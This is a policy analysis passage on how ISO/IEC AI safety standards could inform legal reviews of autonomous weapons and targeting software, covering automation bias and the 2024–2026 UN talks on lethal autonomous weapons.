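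Assaad and Dorsey doubt that developers can build safeguards for proportionality into a system. However, some armed forces already automate part of the proportionality assessment. The ICRC notes that they use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, and that commanders treat the estimate as one source of information. A technical standard could help engineers check the accuracy of such estimates, but it could not determine whether the expected deaths would be excessive relative to the military advantage.

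### Leaving targeting out

Another option is to apply safety standards to the vehicle and accidents, and leave targeting to commanders and their lawyers. Similarly, the preamble to the EU's AI Act leaves lethal force to public international law. The European Defence Agency also separates safety from mission matters, but it does so to sort risks rather than to keep engineers away from targeting.

This division suits the supply truck, which has no targets, and the parts of a munition that keep the warhead from arming too early. It also keeps legal judgements with people.

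Its weakness is that target recognition is an engineered component like any other, and leaving it out would give the least scrutiny to a part whose errors can kill civilians directly. The boundary is also hard to draw. A function that calls off an attack when it detects people nearby looks like a safety function, but it may rely on the same camera and neural network that chose the target. The ICRC's working paper calls it essential to ensure that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets are adequately predictable and reliable.

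A more workable boundary separates measuring what the targeting software does from deciding whether to attack. Engineers can use civil methods to find out how often the munition mistakes an airport's radar for a military one, but not to decide whether to launch it on a particular occasion. Standards could then apply to every part of the munition, but no certificate would count as a judgment on an attack. This seems the most defensible of the responses, but it depends on people remembering this limit.

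### Mistaking a certificate for permission

An officer under pressure might read "functional safety assessed" on a screen and assume that somebody has approved the targets as well. If such mistakes were common, a certificate could do more harm than good.

Assaad and Dorsey offer the nearest thing to a real case: Lavender and Gospel, two programs that Israeli forces used in choosing targets in Gaza. Reports they cite indicate that programs of this kind contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm. Yet Assaad and Dorsey think both programs could in principle have met the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, because the problem lay less in their design than in how the forces used them. If a legal review can give false comfort, so can an engineering certificate, which does not address the law at all. Assaad and Dorsey still want more technical assurance, together with legal checks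 throughout a system's life.

The danger comes from how people read the certificate. Abandoning the tests behind it would leave the officer with less information and the same pressure. As a simpler remedy, a ministry could require every certificate for a weapon to state that it does not cover the lawfulness of any attack, just as ISO/IEC 42006 requires a notice about product labels.

However, people ignore labels. The ICRC warns of automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, and says that stress makes it worse. It is unclear how often officers would mistake a safety certificate for legal clearance. An army could test this by giving two groups of officers the same doubtful targets and showing the certificate to only one group.

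### How conformity evidence can inform a review

Work done under ISO/IEC standards can supply some of the technical facts a weapon reviewer needs. The table uses the loitering munition as an example.

| Evidence | Standard that could help | What the reviewer learns | What the commander still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates for each type of object | ISO/IEC 42119 series | How often the munition attacks civilian radars | Whether there are civilian radars in the area today |
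| Limits of use | ISO/IEC 5259 series, on what the data cover | Which conditions to attach to the approval | Whether those conditions hold for this attack |
| Logs | ISO/IEC 42001 controls | Whether investigators could reconstruct a strike | Whether to suspend use after a suspicious strike |
| Means of intervention | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | How late an operator can call off an attack | Whether to call it off |

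An overall error rate can hide the error that matters most to the lawyer. If only 20 of the 600 trials included a civilian airport radar and the munition ignored all 20, the true rate of attacks on such radars could still be as high as about 14%. The reviewer could ask for more trials with civilian radars, or approve the munition only for areas without them. Either way, the trials should include attempts to deceive the system.

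A review could also limit the munition to certain types of radar and to flights of up to 30 minutes. Such limits turn engineering evidence into instructions that a commander can follow. The commander must still use judgement, because a munition that stays within these limits can still strike a radar next to an occupied school.

Changes after approval are a further problem. Assaad and Dorsey point out that a single review before fielding is not enough for a model that keeps changing, and that people may also find new uses for a system that stays the same. Their example is Project Maven, an American program for analysing video that its operators experimented with and later used for targeting. A ministry could require a new legal review whenever a significant change triggers new assessments under ISO/IEC 42001. This would work only if somebody reported the new use, and officers who improvise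 with a tool may not think of it as a change.

Buyers may also be unable to inspect the systems they review. Turkey said in its September statement that it does not read anything in the talks' final report as requiring states to share source code or training data. An army that buys a foreign munition may therefore have to rely on the supplier's test reports and certificates, unless its contract entitles it to more.

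### Software that advises commanders

A program that marks enemy tanks on a map may never go through a weapon review, because it does not fire anything and its owner may not consider it a means or method of warfare. The ICRC thinks that states must review such software if it is part of a weapon system or part of how forces are expected to use one. The map program would meet that test if officers used its marks to decide what to strike. For other software that influences decisions to use force or detain people, the ICRC recommends similar reviews at least as good practice, which implies that the law may not require them.

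Reviewing the program's accuracy would not be enough, because a faster program can let more errors get past the officer who checks its marks, even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose 2% of the marks are wrong. If the program produces ten marks a day, one officer has 48 minutes in an eight-hour shift to check each mark and catches nine of every ten errors, so about one wrong mark gets through every 50 days. If the program produces 100 marks a day, the officer has less than five minutes for each and perhaps catches only half the errors. About one wrong mark then gets through every day, 50 times as many as before.

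The ICRC warns that an officer who reviews possible targets marked by a program can become a human rubber stamp. The law still requires the officer to assess all the information reasonably available, and an attack based only on the program's output would not meet that requirement. An army could limit how many marked targets each officer reviews, which probably matters more than raising the program's accuracy by another percentage point. No SC 42 standard sets that limit, though ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, may help a team plan how to determine it.

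The ICRC's recommendations on such software are worded more like safety standards than its other writing on AI discussed here. They say developers should test the software in conditions that include realistic civilians and a deceptive enemy, and should study how users behave. Developers should test again when the use changes or when reports from the field show worse results than expected. They should also tell users about the limits of the tests, such as whether all of them were done in simulation. Because errors can be grave, the ICRC wants developers to apply "particularly stringent reliability and safety assurance standards". The recommendation does not name any standards, so a developer could not claim conformity with it.

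The ICRC adds that when several programs feed one decision, an error in the first can spread through the rest. If a mapping program marks a lorry as a tank, a second program may recommend a bomb to use on it, and a third may put it at the top of the day's target list. Certifying each program separately would not reveal this problem, so the army would have to test all three together.

The ICRC does not want commanders to give up such tools. Software that tracks where civilians are, or recognises the emblem on a hospital roof, could help them take precautions. An army could set an ordinary requirement for this, for example that the program must recognise 99% of marked hospitals in stated conditions. The commander would still need to look for the hospitals it missed.

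### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. They decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on the elements of a possible new instrument.

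The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, mentions no technical standards, though much of it would be familiar to a safety engineer. The draft says states should test lethal autonomous weapons, including in realistic simulations of their use, and make sure that operators understand the weapons' limits. States should also reduce bias in data sets and automation bias in users, and be able to switch a weapon off in time or equip it to disable itself. The draft would also stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters through machine learning without human intervention. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a similar restriction for AI that affects a safety function.

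The draft does not specify how many tests a state needs or what results are good enough. It also uses "should" for these measures, which in an ISO/IEC document would make them recommendations. Its prohibitions are firmer, and one forbids using an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires.

A later draft, from July 2026, added more technical language. According to the ICRC's working paper, it had requirements on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and on testing in realistic and variable environments. A phrase such as "adequately predictable and reliable" would probably fail the ISO/IEC rule that requirements must be checkable. Diplomats may prefer such a phrase because states with different weapons can all accept it. Standards could help make it checkable by defining how to measure reliability and report the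 uncertainty, but they could not settle how much reliability IHL requires.

The ICRC considered the July text a good enough basis for a treaty but found two serious omissions. The text did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, since some of those people may be wounded or surrendering. Better test results would not fully answer the ICRC's objection, because it also considers such weapons ethically unacceptable.

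The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the talks' progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can, without a human operator intervening, identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life.

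In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari explains why this wording may reach further than states intended. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would exclude a military weather station that helps a missile battery but isn't needed for it to fire. The new wording may cover any sensor or program capable of supplying data for an autonomous attack, which might then need an Article 36 review. The chair of the talks maintained that the meaning had not changed. On Sari's literal reading, the map program could need a review if it can pass coordinates to the loitering munition, and so could the supply truck if its cameras can do the same. A ministry would then have legal reasons to want good technical records for equipment it did not buy as a weapon.

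The next step was the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, where most states wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text was weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

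States agreed on 21 November that the experts would draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they put off deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is finished. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

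It is unclear whether the new instrument will refer to technical standards, or whether UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, has taken a position on those of ISO and IEC. Even if the instrument is voluntary, the experts could ask states to use a common format to report error rates, test conditions and the time an operator needs to intervene. For now, each state decides how reliable an autonomous weapon has to be. Some have their own rules, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, but a ministry that buys a loitering munition in 2027 will have no internationally agreed reliability figure to put in the contract.
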